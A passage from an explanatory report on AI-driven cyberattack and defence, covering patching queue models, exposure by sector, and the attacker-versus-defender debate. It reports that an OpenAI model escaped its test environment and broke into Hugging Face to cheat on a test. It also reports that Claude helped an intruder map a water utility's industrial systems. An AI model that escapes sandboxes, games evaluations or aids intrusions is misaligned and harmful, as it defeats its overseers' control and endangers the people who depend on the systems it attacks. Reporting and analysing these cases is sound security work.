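| Every rate doubled | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the second row, attackers arrive twice as fast but don't leave any sooner, so their growth rate almost quadruples and overtakes the rate of discovery. When θ doubles as well, attackers leave twice as fast, and defenders are better off than at the start. If every rate doubles, each flaw still attracts 34 exploits, but twice as many flaws appear each month, so the number of attacks per month also doubles.

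Equal speed-ups can therefore break the defence, leave it unchanged or improve it. AI that writes exploits faster would presumably raise θ, so the third row seems at least as plausible as the second. But the low figure of 6.6 depends on attackers leaving after one exploit, and a criminal group with a working exploit is more likely to use it on many victims.

The infinite average doesn't mean that every flaw attracts endless attacks, and in practice attackers would run out of machines to attack. Cosandal and colleagues also study a second version in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw. The average number of attacks then stays finite, so it doesn't jump suddenly from manageable to unlimited.

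The best way for defenders to divide their effort depends less on how attackers behave. If a unit of discovery costs as much as a unit of patching, defenders should first fund enough patching to keep up with new flaws, then split the rest equally between discovery and extra patching. For example, if the total budget is 0.7 and new flaws arrive at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time, the best split is 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for patching. But AI has probably made discovery much cheaper than patching, so the best division of money would be different.

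### A queue fitted to real repairs

In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) tested a queue model on 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024. They used the dates when each flaw was reported and fixed to reconstruct how many were open at any time. They then looked for the number of workers and the repair capacity that would make the model reproduce this history.

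The fit was close, but it came from dividing the history into ten periods and fitting each one separately. A model with that much freedom should match the past well, so the close fit doesn't show that it can predict the next surge. Within the fitted periods, the number of workers barely changed, while repair capacity varied about ninefold. The constant capacity of 300 in the worked example is therefore a considerable simplification.

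Repair times also had a long tail, as installation times do, with very slow repairs much more common than an exponential curve would predict. The threshold that Cosandal and colleagues found depends on their assumption that repair times are exponential. With a tail as long as the one Yun and colleagues describe, any steady exponential growth in attackers would make the average number of exploits infinite, however fast the typical repair. Defenders would need to deal with the slowest repairs as well as speed up typical ones.

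Yun and colleagues also modelled the effect of AI in a separate example with invented rates. In their model, a flaw disappears when somebody patches or exploits it. When flaws arrived four times as fast, and attack and defence sped up by the same factor, the usual backlog didn't change, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. That increase is exactly fourfold, although their introduction calls it "superlinear". When the defence didn't speed up, exploits rose to 13.23.

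Those totals appear too low. Five flaws arrive per unit of time at the start, and defenders can patch at most 2.5. If the backlog is steady, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, not 2.06. In the last case, 20 flaws arrive and defenders can still patch only 2.5, so attackers must exploit at least 17.5. The fourfold increase still holds, because speeding up every process by the same factor multiplies all the totals by that factor.

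A bigger problem is that the model assumes every unpatched flaw is eventually exploited, so attackers use at least half of all flaws at the start of this example. VulnCheck's ratio for 2026 was about 1.4%. Attackers ignore most flaws, and a model that leaves this out will exaggerate the harm caused by slow repairs.

Yun and colleagues also trained a program to decide when to put more effort into repairs. In simulation, it cut the average number of open flaws from 268 to 147 with the same total effort. Real projects would probably gain less because the model treats all repair workers as interchangeable. Someone who maintains a video library can't easily switch to fixing a database during a quiet week.

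In a related study, *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) applied the method to a logistics company's security tickets and compared the results with its staff records, a rare outside check on a fitted model. In one period the model estimated 107 workers, and the company had 106. Estimates of how much work they completed were less reliable. The model was about 10% too low for the longest period, but for a short transitional one it estimated 32.9 tickets a day when the true figure was 23.6. The reported accuracy of 91–96% doesn't reflect that error.

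Neither dataset records any attacks, so only the defenders' half of these models has much evidence behind it:

| Quantity | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|
| Dates of reports and fixes | Measured, for open-source flaws and one company's tickets |
| Number of workers and repair capacity | Fitted to those dates, then checked at the company |
| Size of the latent pool and rate of new flaws | Assumed |
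| How fast attackers gather and exploit flaws | Assumed |
| How much AI speeds up each side | Assumed |

The open-source data probably also make defenders look better than they are, because the data include only flaws with a fix date. Adding the flaws that nobody ever fixed would make the long tail even longer.

Organisations could replace some of the assumptions with measurements. Faghani suggests estimating repair capacity from closed tickets, the rate of new flaws from past defects and release schedules, and AI's effect on discovery by comparing its findings with those of older methods. The attackers' growth rate is much harder to measure, because it requires counting the groups using each flaw week by week. Google did something like this for the BeyondTrust flaw, but one flaw is not enough to estimate a general rate.

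## Which sectors and regions stay exposed longest

Mathematical models of the race usually give all defenders the same repair rate. In practice a phone may install a fix overnight, while a controller in a power station may never get one. How long a sector stays exposed depends mainly on:

- how long its equipment lasts
- whether anyone still produces updates for it
- how often the owner can switch it off
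- whether a regulator or safety team has to approve changes
- how much money and how many security staff the owner has
- whether attackers can reach it from the internet
- whether anyone is responsible for the code

The last column of the table shows the estimated number of years from December 2026 until nine in ten of a sector's systems either get fixes within days or are hard for attackers to reach.

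| Sector | Equipment life (years) | Updates | Downtime and approval | Staff and money | Reachable from the internet | Responsible for the code | Estimated years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers, phones, cloud services | 3–7 | Automatic | Minutes, no approval | Plenty | Yes | Maker | 1–3 |
| Banks | 5–30 | Mostly | Short outages, regulated | Plenty | Partly | Bank and suppliers | 2–5 |
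| Hospitals and medical devices | About 15 | Often end early | Little downtime, safety checks | Limited | Partly | Device maker | 6–14 |
| Electricity, water, factories | 15–30 | Often none | Sometimes once a year, several approvals | Few specialists | Increasingly | Equipment maker, if it still exists | 8–27 |
| Local government and schools | 5–15 | Mostly | Nights and holidays | Little | Yes | Suppliers | 4–10 |
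| Small firms | 3–10 | Mostly | Flexible | Very little | Partly | Suppliers | 3–8 |
| Home routers and connected devices | 5–10 | Often end early | Flexible | None | Routers always | Maker, for a few years | 5–12 |
| Abandoned open-source components | As long as the product | None, unless somebody steps in | Depends on the product | None | Depends on the product | Nobody | 5–20 |

The years of exposure and the equipment lifetimes are judgements, except for the industrial lifetime. The ranges for hospitals and industry come from a simple calculation. If hospitals replace their devices evenly over 15 years, nine in ten of today's devices will be gone after 13.5 years. If they also isolate 8% of the original devices each year, that takes about six years. Industrial plants can make changes less often, so the calculation assumes they isolate 5% a year. Replacing or isolating nine in ten pieces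 of industrial equipment then takes about eight years if the equipment lasts 15 years, or 27 years if it lasts 30 and none is isolated. Both calculations assume that new equipment gets prompt updates, which is optimistic.

Published repair times are hard to use for ranking sectors because they depend heavily on who collected them. ITPro's *Vulnerability management complexity is leaving enterprises at serious risk* cites research by the security firm Black Duck in which utilities were the slowest sector, taking an average of 876 days to close critical flaws at medium-sized sites. Check Point's *What the 2026 Exposure Gap Report Reveals About Remediation* gives utilities an average of about 12.6 hours, roughly 1,700 times faster. The two firms probably counted different kinds of problems among different customers, and neither average is a good guide to how long a pump controller stays unpatched.

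Data on break-ins cover more organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers breaches up to November 2025, found that attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 38% of breaches in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. These shares also depend on how often attackers get in by other means, so a low share doesn't mean that a sector patches quickly. Healthcare, for example, had the lowest share of the four, but Cobalt (2025), a company that tests defences by attacking them, found it among the slowest of 13 industries to fix serious flaws.

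### Browsers, cloud services and banks

Browsers, newer phones and cloud services are exposed for the shortest time because their makers can deliver fixes without waiting for each customer. Murphy and Stone therefore advise organisations with weak security teams to consider replacing software they run themselves with a well-maintained service (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025).

But cloud customers still control their own passwords and permissions, and they are slow to fix problems with them. Among suppliers to other organisations whose cloud accounts Verizon examined, only 23% had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. It took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions.

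Skilled staff don't guarantee fast fixes either. Technology firms took an average of 98 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 74, while finance, government and manufacturing got faster, according to Synack's *The Tech Sector’s Critical Vulnerability Paradox*. The estimate of one to three years for this group allows for such delays and for people who keep a phone after its updates end.

Banks have some very old software, but they also have money, staff and regulators who check on them. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) suggests that stronger AI models may require some American financial firms to reassess their risks and update their written policies. Updating policies doesn't fix vulnerable software, but regulators who examine a bank can ask why a server is still unpatched.

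Well-funded firms can still fail to patch critical flaws, as Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, did in 2017. In March it received a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a component of its web applications. Its staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed on 30 July. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its patching. Most banks are probably better organised, but they have similar collections of old systems, so two to five years seems a reasonable estimate of how long they will stay exposed.

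### Hospitals and medical devices

A hospital can often update its office computers as other organisations do, but a scanner or an infusion pump is harder to update. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023) calls a device "legacy" if it can't reasonably be protected against current threats. Many of these devices still work well after the maker's support ends, so a hospital may have to choose between replacing a useful machine and continuing to use it even though it is insecure.

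Many hospitals keep using insecure medical devices. RunSafe Security (2026), which sells protection for such devices, surveyed 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany. Embedded Computing Design's summary, *RunSafe Security Releases 2026 Medical Device Cybersecurity Index* (2026), reports that 28% of respondents said they ran devices past the end of support, and 44% said they used devices with known, unpatched flaws.

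Installing an available fix on an old medical device often takes more than a year, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Condition*, partly because the American regulator, the FDA, has to validate security changes. That may overstate the legal obstacle, since security fixes don't always need new FDA clearance, according to a guide by the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber. The maker still has to test that the fix doesn't change how the device treats patients. The guide also says that the newer American law on device security does not apply retroactively to devices already in use.

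SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Claroty found flaws that attackers were known to exploit in 99% of 351 healthcare organisations. Large organisations will almost always have at least one such flaw, even if few of their devices are affected. The 351 had about 2.25 million connected medical devices, or roughly 6,400 each. If one device in 1,000 had such a flaw, an organisation of that size would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.999^6,400).

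The most dangerous devices in Claroty's count were the 1% of devices, about 22,500, that had a flaw ransomware groups were known to use and were also insecurely connected to the internet. That averages around 64 per organisation, so staff who isolated two a week would finish in about 32 weeks. A hospital could therefore deal with its worst cases long before it replaced its old equipment.

Isolating a hospital's devices isn't enough if the rest of its network is weak. Healthcare Dive reports that attackers rarely target the devices themselves, but that an attack on the network can force staff to shut them down. Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes* names outside partners and legacy systems as the biggest risk, and a hospital cannot patch its partners' computers.

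Hospitals are buying devices more carefully. In RunSafe's survey, 56% of respondents had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025. But if devices last 15 years, a third of today's will still be in use after ten years, even if every new one is secure.

### Electricity, water and factories

Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, has the longest estimated exposure. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) describes owners who depend on one supplier's built-in software for 15 to 30 years. Some plants still run Windows XP, and some can install updates only during an annual shutdown. Operations, safety and maintenance staff have to approve each change, and sometimes quality and compliance staff do too. The paper comes from three employees of a company that sells industrial security, but these constraints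 are well known in the industry.

Operators often have no patch to install. Dragos (2026), another industrial security company, found that 26% of advisories about industrial flaws in 2025 came with neither a fix nor any other way to reduce the risk, so patching faster would not help with those. Dragos also judged that only 2% of the flaws relevant to industrial control systems needed immediate action, which gives an operator with few staff a manageable place to start.

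Emergency shutdowns are also riskier here than in an office. If security software automatically cuts off a controller that behaves strangely, it may stop a production line or shut down a chemical reactor. Solsona Zea and colleagues stress that few people understand both industrial equipment and security well enough to decide under pressure whether to cut off a controller. An operator can't fix this shortage by hiring ordinary IT staff, and training specialists takes years.

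The estimate of 8 to 27 years is wide because it covers very different plants. A modern factory that has separated its machines from its office network could be near the low end. A small water utility with unsupported controllers and no security staff could be at the high end, unless somebody pays for new equipment.

### Local government, schools and small firms

Local governments and schools mostly use ordinary software that still gets updates, but their main difficulty is a shortage of staff to install them. Tenable's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* tracked repairs of one flaw in network equipment that spies had exploited. Education was among the three slowest sectors, along with energy and transport. Government organisations took an average of 116 days, although American federal agencies were supposed to finish in seven. One flaw isn't enough to rank sectors in general, but it shows that an official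 deadline may have little effect if staff are busy with other work. Local governments and schools may stay exposed for 4 to 10 years, allowing for slow budgets and old systems that only one supplier understands.

Small firms can change course faster, and one that moves its email and accounts to a cloud service gets much of the provider's security at once. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) is more worried about mid-sized manufacturers, which often have their own servers but no round-the-clock security team. He cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 57% of small and medium-sized firms thought a security problem could put them out of business.

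Criminals already attack small firms with ransomware. It was involved in 88% of small-business breaches in Verizon's 2025 data, compared with 44% of all breaches, according to DomainTools. The estimate of three to eight years depends mostly on how many small firms hand their systems to someone who can look after them.

### Home routers and abandoned code

A home router is always connected to the internet, and its owner may not look at it for years. The maker can stop producing updates long before the router stops working. The owner sees no change when the updates stop, and so has no obvious reason to replace the router. Cameras and other connected devices have the same problem, although a router can shield some of them from direct attack.

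Attackers are increasingly targeting similar equipment at companies. DomainTools reports that network edge devices and VPNs, which let staff connect from outside, rose from 3% to 22% of the targets in Verizon's 2025 data. Those figures cover organisations, not homes, and business equipment is usually more valuable to criminals, but fewer people monitor home routers. If most home routers last 5 to 10 years and some are already unsupported when a household buys them, 5 to 12 years of exposure seems plausible.

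Abandoned open-source components can last even longer because they are hidden inside other products. Murphy and Stone give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL. The fix was simple, but makers of industrial control systems and other equipment took weeks to include it in their products, and products whose makers had gone out of business never received it.

If a component has been abandoned, there may be nobody to write the fix. Even active projects struggle to cope with reports, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links the closure of curl's bug bounty programme to an excess of reports. Anyone can repair open-source code, with or without AI, but they still have to persuade the makers of each product to use the fix. The range of 5 to 20 years therefore depends more on the products that contain the component than on the component itself.

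### Why slow organisations used to escape

Many of these organisations have had weak security for years without suffering a serious attack. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that a shortage of skilled attackers protected them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Far more organisations have weak defences than skilled criminals have time to attack.
2. Criminals therefore choose the targets that repay their effort, and most weak organisations escape notice.
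3. AI makes each attack cheaper, lets less skilled people attack, and makes attackers harder to identify and punish.
4. Organisations that relied on escaping notice will face many more attacks, and can't modernise quickly enough to avoid them.

Cheaper attacks can put small firms at risk even if the attacks succeed no more often. Suppose a small firm could pay a ransom of $10,000 and one attack in ten succeeds. Verizon found that 31% of ransomware victims paid, so an average attempt would bring in $310 (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.31). A criminal who spends $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time on each attempt loses money, but the firm becomes worth attacking if an AI can do the work for $50. A successful run on one of AISI's practice networks cost roughly that much in December 2026.

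The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a good test of the argument. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, so no skilled person had to choose each victim. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Because spreading took almost no effort, obscurity didn't protect organisations that hadn't installed the update.

Evidence from the AI period is less clear. The PaperCut campaign, reportedly the work of hundreds of AI agents, fits the argument well, but Dragos' figures on industrial ransomware fit only partly. Attacks rose 64% in 2025 while the number of groups rose from 80 to 119 (49%), so the average group made only about 10% more attacks. Most of the growth came from new groups, as one would expect if attacking had become easier. But most of that year came before the strongest models were released, and the figures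 don't show that AI attracted the new groups.

The slow rise in VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws can't settle the question either, because the argument is that there will be more victims, and the count doesn't measure victims. One exploit used against 10,000 neglected companies would add only one to the count.

Murphy and Stone doubt that fear of a government response will keep attackers from causing too much damage. They argue that restraint is harder to maintain with more attackers, and that attackers misjudge the damage anyway, as those who hit the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 seem to have done. They accept that AI can help slower organisations, for example by listing every machine on a network, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But each organisation has to fit such a tool to its own systems, and one that waits until it has been attacked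 may find everyone else trying to hire the same few specialists.

The argument is convincing for organisations that run their own old systems. It is weaker for those that mainly use cloud services, because the supplier can install updates quickly even if the customer is slow to do so. A 2025 government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, but some of the others may have had automatic updates and seen no need for a policy.

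### Are old industrial systems safer than they look?

Operators of old industrial systems sometimes reply that attackers can't reach them, don't understand them and wouldn't profit from them.

Isolation is the strongest of these defences where it really exists. A controller with no connection to any other network is safe from most remote attacks, however many flaws it has. Solsona Zea and colleagues argue that this isolation is disappearing, since plants now share login and backup services with the office network and let suppliers connect from outside. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that intruders moved quickly through networks with few internal barriers, and were slower and easier to notice where the barriers were good.

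An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 supports both sides. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an unknown attacker, already inside the utility's office network, was using Anthropic's Claude to gather information. Claude identified a server connecting the office to the industrial systems as a valuable target and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further, but Claude had found the server without being asked to look for industrial systems.

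The same case weakens the argument that variety protects industrial equipment. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* points out that this equipment uses unusual software and communication methods, and that finding new flaws in it often requires direct access to a device. Dragos adds that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on ordinary IT. These obstacles probably slow the discovery of zero-days in controllers. But an attacker may need only to find an old Windows computer or a weak password, and Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* concludes that the AI supplied the industrial knowledge the Monterrey attacker lacked.

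Being unprofitable to attack is the weakest defence a sector can have. Ransomware groups hit 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025. More than two-thirds were manufacturers, which lose money every hour a production line is stopped. By contrast, Surnow notes in *Who Pays?* that farming and mining had relatively few incidents that year, perhaps because they have fewer digital connections and less personal data.

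Profit also matters little to a government preparing for a conflict. RUSI reported that about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 appeared to involve states. According to Dragos, a group that overlaps with the Russian-linked Sandworm tried to disrupt heat and power plants and renewable-energy systems in Poland in December 2025. These attackers may be willing to find a way in and wait for years, so long exposure is especially useful to them.

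In its account of the Monterrey attack, Dragos said it had not seen AI disrupt industrial systems on its own, and that current models gave attackers no new industrial techniques. Dragos wrote this before AI models took over AISI's hardest practice network, which simulated a research company rather than a power plant. Attackers still seem likely to reach industrial systems through ordinary weaknesses long before they need new flaws in turbines.

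### Differences between regions

The same factors apply to whole countries. Where security specialists are scarce, a company may have nobody to install an update or notice an intruder. Organisations with little money keep equipment longer and may buy it second-hand, when much of its support period has passed. People who use unlicensed software may not get updates, or may block them in case an update stops the program from working.

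Surveys suggest that many businesses lack basic defences even in rich countries. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone also cite the World Economic Forum's 2024 review, which found an alarming and growing gap between the best- and worst-prepared organisations.

How widely people use AI is a rough guide to how quickly poorer regions could adopt AI defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts usage above 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This is a weak proxy for security, because a country's banks may have excellent defenders even if few of its citizens use a chatbot, but it suggests that expertise in using AI will spread unevenly. In May 2025, the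 NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027.

Surnow expects small firms and foreign firms to lose most from AI-powered attacks, partly because they have had less access to the best American models, which are restricted. If American companies become harder to attack, criminals who seek large ransoms may turn to rich companies elsewhere. She suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan customers' networks without giving the customers the model.

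Restricted access to AI models is probably a smaller problem than the shortage of staff. Open-weight models are only months behind the restricted ones, and a defender in Nairobi can download the same ones as an attacker. Old equipment and untrained staff can delay repairs for years. A scanning service would do little for an organisation that can't act on the results.

An organisation in a country with few specialists and much second-hand equipment might stay exposed two to six years longer than a similar one in a rich country. This estimate allows for the extra life of used machines and the time needed to train staff. The gap could be smaller where organisations went straight to phones and cloud services, because they have fewer old servers to replace. Some places with weak defences will see few attacks for a while, because less depends on their computers.

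### Long exposure and serious harm

The systems that stay exposed longest are not always the most dangerous. A rough measure of expected harm is:

years exposed × chance of a successful attack each year × harm per attack

Suppose a home camera is exposed for ten years, and each year there is a 5% chance of a break-in that costs its owner £100. The expected harm is £50. A water plant exposed for only six months, with a 1% annual chance of an attack that costs £200 million, has an expected harm of £1 million. But if there are ten million such cameras, their combined expected harm is £500 million, before counting any attacks that criminals launch from them.

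For *The Big One* (2026), Axios asked seven former senior officials and other leading experts about a major AI-enabled attack, and several raised concerns about water and electricity. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, told Axios that an attack by AI agents out of their owner's control would probably hit a less protected sector, such as water or food. Millions of people can depend on a single utility. The one in Monterrey serves about five million, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026).

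Hospitals stay exposed for a long time, and attacks on them can harm people who cannot wait for care. In RunSafe's survey, 24% of organisations reported attacks that affected medical devices, and 80% of those attacks disrupted patient care. If each organisation had one attack, roughly a fifth of those surveyed had patient care disrupted. By contrast, most users may get the fix for a browser flaw within days, but so many people use the same browser that a brief exposure can still produce many victims.

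The owner of a system often bears only part of the harm, so its own losses may not justify the cost of better security. Patients suffer when a hospital shuts down its scanners, and the records stolen from Equifax belonged mostly to people who hadn't chosen to deal with the company. The damage can also far exceed the attacker's profit. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its victims paid about $250,000 in ransom.

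## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

An AI model may help a bank's security team more than it helps the bank's attackers, but at a water utility it may help the attackers more. Experts who disagree about which side AI favours are often thinking of different defenders or different years. But most of their arguments are about lasting features of attack and defence rather than the abilities of this year's models.

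### The case for defenders

Schneier argues in his essay for CSO that tools for finding flaws are more valuable to defenders, because a defender who finds a flaw can remove it for good. Suppose a software company and a criminal group each spend $1,000 scanning the invented document server, and both find the overflow. Once the company releases a fix, the criminals can't use the overflow against any server that has installed it, though they can still use it against the clinic that never does. The criminals have no comparable way to make the company's discovery useless.

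Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in new software because they usually have the source code and can scan it before release. But he also thinks AI will soon be able to find flaws in a commercial product from the shipped copy alone. Having the source code would then be less of an advantage, although developers could still search for flaws before release.

Defenders can also pool data about attacks, while attackers have to operate in secret, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But attackers can spread the cost of an exploit, since one may work on thousands of targets.

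Finally, defenders can remove the routes an attacker could take, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) describes as their most powerful move. Suppose 200 office computers can connect to a hospital's records server, but only ten need to. If the hospital cuts off the other 190, an intruder who has taken over one of the 200 at random has a 5% chance of a direct route to the records, instead of a 100% chance. But someone has to know which ten computers need the connection. The Alliance accepts that many organisations run custom programs that nobody there understands, and that in those organisations AI "simply creates a more accurate backlog".

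In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI suits defenders better than attackers, because it is good at fast, accurate detection and bad at the creativity and deception that attacks require. His example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion almost at once with the help of its own AI agents.

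This suggests that a fast, noisy AI is easy to catch if the victim has good detection, but it is weaker evidence about an AI told to stay hidden. Maschmeyer's view of AI's creativity looks dated now that the Astra models have taken over the practice network Zero Energy by testing their own hypotheses. But Zero Energy had no security team to respond to alarms, so his point about detection still stands.

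Some advocates of AI defence cite results from businesses. BusinessGhana's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* covers a World Economic Forum report, which found that organisations using AI extensively for security cut the average cost of a breach by up to $1.9 million and dealt with breaches about 80 days sooner. Those organisations probably also have more money and larger security teams, so AI may account for only part of these improvements.

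### The case for attackers

Defenders have to guard every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. Withers thinks AI could make this imbalance worse by making good defence more expensive. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but the strongest AI models do better the longer they run, and every hour costs money. Suppose a thorough scan costs $10,000 per program. A company with 1,000 programs would have to spend $10 million to scan them all, while an attacker could scan the five that look weakest for $50,000.

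The gap is smaller if many of the company's programs are common products, because the maker can pay for one scan on behalf of every customer. By Withers' own account, the price of a given level of AI ability has also dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, so the same scan might cost $1 million a year later. But by then attackers might be using a stronger model that could find flaws the cheaper scan had missed. Withers expects stronger models to keep finding new flaws, because he considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible. Mozilla's Bobby Holley, however, has called defects "finite".

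Attackers can also tolerate far more errors than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) describes criminals who try thousands of targets and need only a few successes. If an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $5,000, the criminals make money as long as more than one attempt in 500 works. But if a company's security agent takes 10,000 actions a month and one in 500 wrongly shuts something down, the agent causes 20 outages a month. A single mistake by a defender can also disrupt many companies at once, as a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

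A failed attempt can be a serious setback for some attackers, however. A criminal who alerts one company can move on to the next, but a spy who wants files from a particular ministry may not get another chance.

Attackers also skip the testing and approval that slow defenders down. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't face. The think tank IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that attackers have stronger incentives to automate. Better planning can reduce the defenders' delay, but they still need to test.

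The last argument is that AI gets clearer feedback when attacking than when defending. As *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains, checking whether an exploit works is usually easy and gives a clear answer, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Patches are harder to check because a patch may block one attack but not variants of it. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written repairs, therefore accepts a patch only if it passes both a security test and a test that the program still works.

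Defenders can get the same feedback as attackers by attacking their own patch until no attack works, which is close to what Zhuo and colleagues recommend. This helps with security but doesn't show whether the patch broke something users need.

### When AI plays both sides

Two experiments set AI attackers against AI defenders and reached nearly opposite results. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches reports that across 23 contests, defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Mayoral-Vilches calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to establish that the sides were equal.

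In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of those rounds, a test confirmed that the defender's patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it.

The difference probably comes mostly from the rules. The 2025 contests gave attackers 15 minutes, which was often too little time for an attack with several stages. In the 2026 experiment, the attacker kept its session and could respond to each repair, so the 117 rounds weren't independent trials. Real attackers usually have more than 15 minutes, but they can't always see the patch, and they can't respond to it if the defender has already removed their access.

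The 2026 experiment also shows that a first repair can be incomplete. After the defender stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. The true share of incomplete repairs could be higher, because the tests covered only exploits that somebody had thought to try.

### Why there may be no general answer

CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in 2025 that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, because they have too many different goals. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 likely effects of AI and reaches the same conclusion.

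AI can make defenders' work easier in some ways and harder in others. It will increase the number and complexity of the systems they have to defend, but it may reduce the number of network connections that staff have to monitor. It can take over tasks in which people make predictable mistakes, but it can also have weaknesses of its own. If a power company removes its manual controls because the AI works well, the company may have nothing to fall back on during an attack.

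How much AI helps attackers also depends on the kind of operation. A criminal who wants any ten victims out of 10,000 benefits greatly from cheap, unreliable attacks. Experts disagree about how much governments gain. Withers argues that attacks on a chosen target now take months of preparation, which helps explain why Russia's cyberattacks played only a modest part in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI that did this work in days could let an army time such attacks to coincide with an invasion. Maschmeyer thinks governments will gain little, because automation makes operations faster but also easier to detect and harder to control. The two mainly disagree about whether AI can be stealthy and precise as well as fast.

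CSET argues that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on decisions that designers, buyers and users have yet to make. The Hugging Face case includes one such decision. When the company tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, safeguards meant to hinder attackers blocked the work, and it had to use Chinese open-weight models. The vetted-access programmes for defenders are an attempt to avoid this problem.

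### Three questions in one dispute

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders can mean who gains first, who gains in the end, or which defenders gain. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by an American scientific advisory body, treats the first two questions separately. It predicts that attackers will gain in the near term, because AI can easily speed up tasks such as finding flaws and deceiving people. Defenders' work is harder to speed up, since it includes checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing fixes without disrupting anything. Later, defenders could gain a structural advantage by using AI to watch and repair their systems continuously, because they can see far more of their own networks than an attacker can.

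The table sorts six positions by the three questions.

| Source | Who gains first | Who gains in the end | Which defenders gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Attackers | Possibly defenders, with enough investment | Those who can see all their systems |
| Maschmeyer, for the Irregular Warfare Initiative | Attackers | Defenders | Large organisations and security companies |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Attackers | Defenders, if they repair faster and remove routes | Those who can act on what AI finds |
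| Schneier, in CSO | Attackers, where fixes are slow | Defenders, at least in new software | Users of new, maintained software |
| Murphy and Stone | Attackers, against weak organisations | Open | Well-equipped technology companies |
| Withers | Defenders, up to 2025 | Possibly attackers | Those who can afford the strongest models |

Much of the disagreement arises because Schneier, who sounds optimistic, is mostly describing software, while Murphy and Stone, who sound grim, are describing the organisations that run it. A browser can become much safer while a small manufacturer with an old server suffers more attacks than ever. Maschmeyer thinks AI will favour defence but expects attackers to find many easy victims at first, particularly among small firms and in countries with weaker defences.

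Withers is the real exception, because he puts the defenders' gains first. Writing in September 2025, he still considered a fully autonomous hacker speculative, but the Astra models' results on Zero Energy make the automation he worried about look much closer. Those runs were also cheap, which makes his argument about rising costs less certain. However, each run's cost covered only an attack on one small network, not the defense of a large one.

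None of these sources gives a firm date by which defenders would gain the advantage. The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Regulation, insurance and safer ways of writing software came only after major security incidents. If that comparison holds, the "near term" could last for years.

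### Whether defenders win in the long run

The argument that defenders will eventually have the advantage holds only if programmers add fewer flaws than defenders remove, organisations install the fixes, and attackers do not get the same results without exploiting software flaws.

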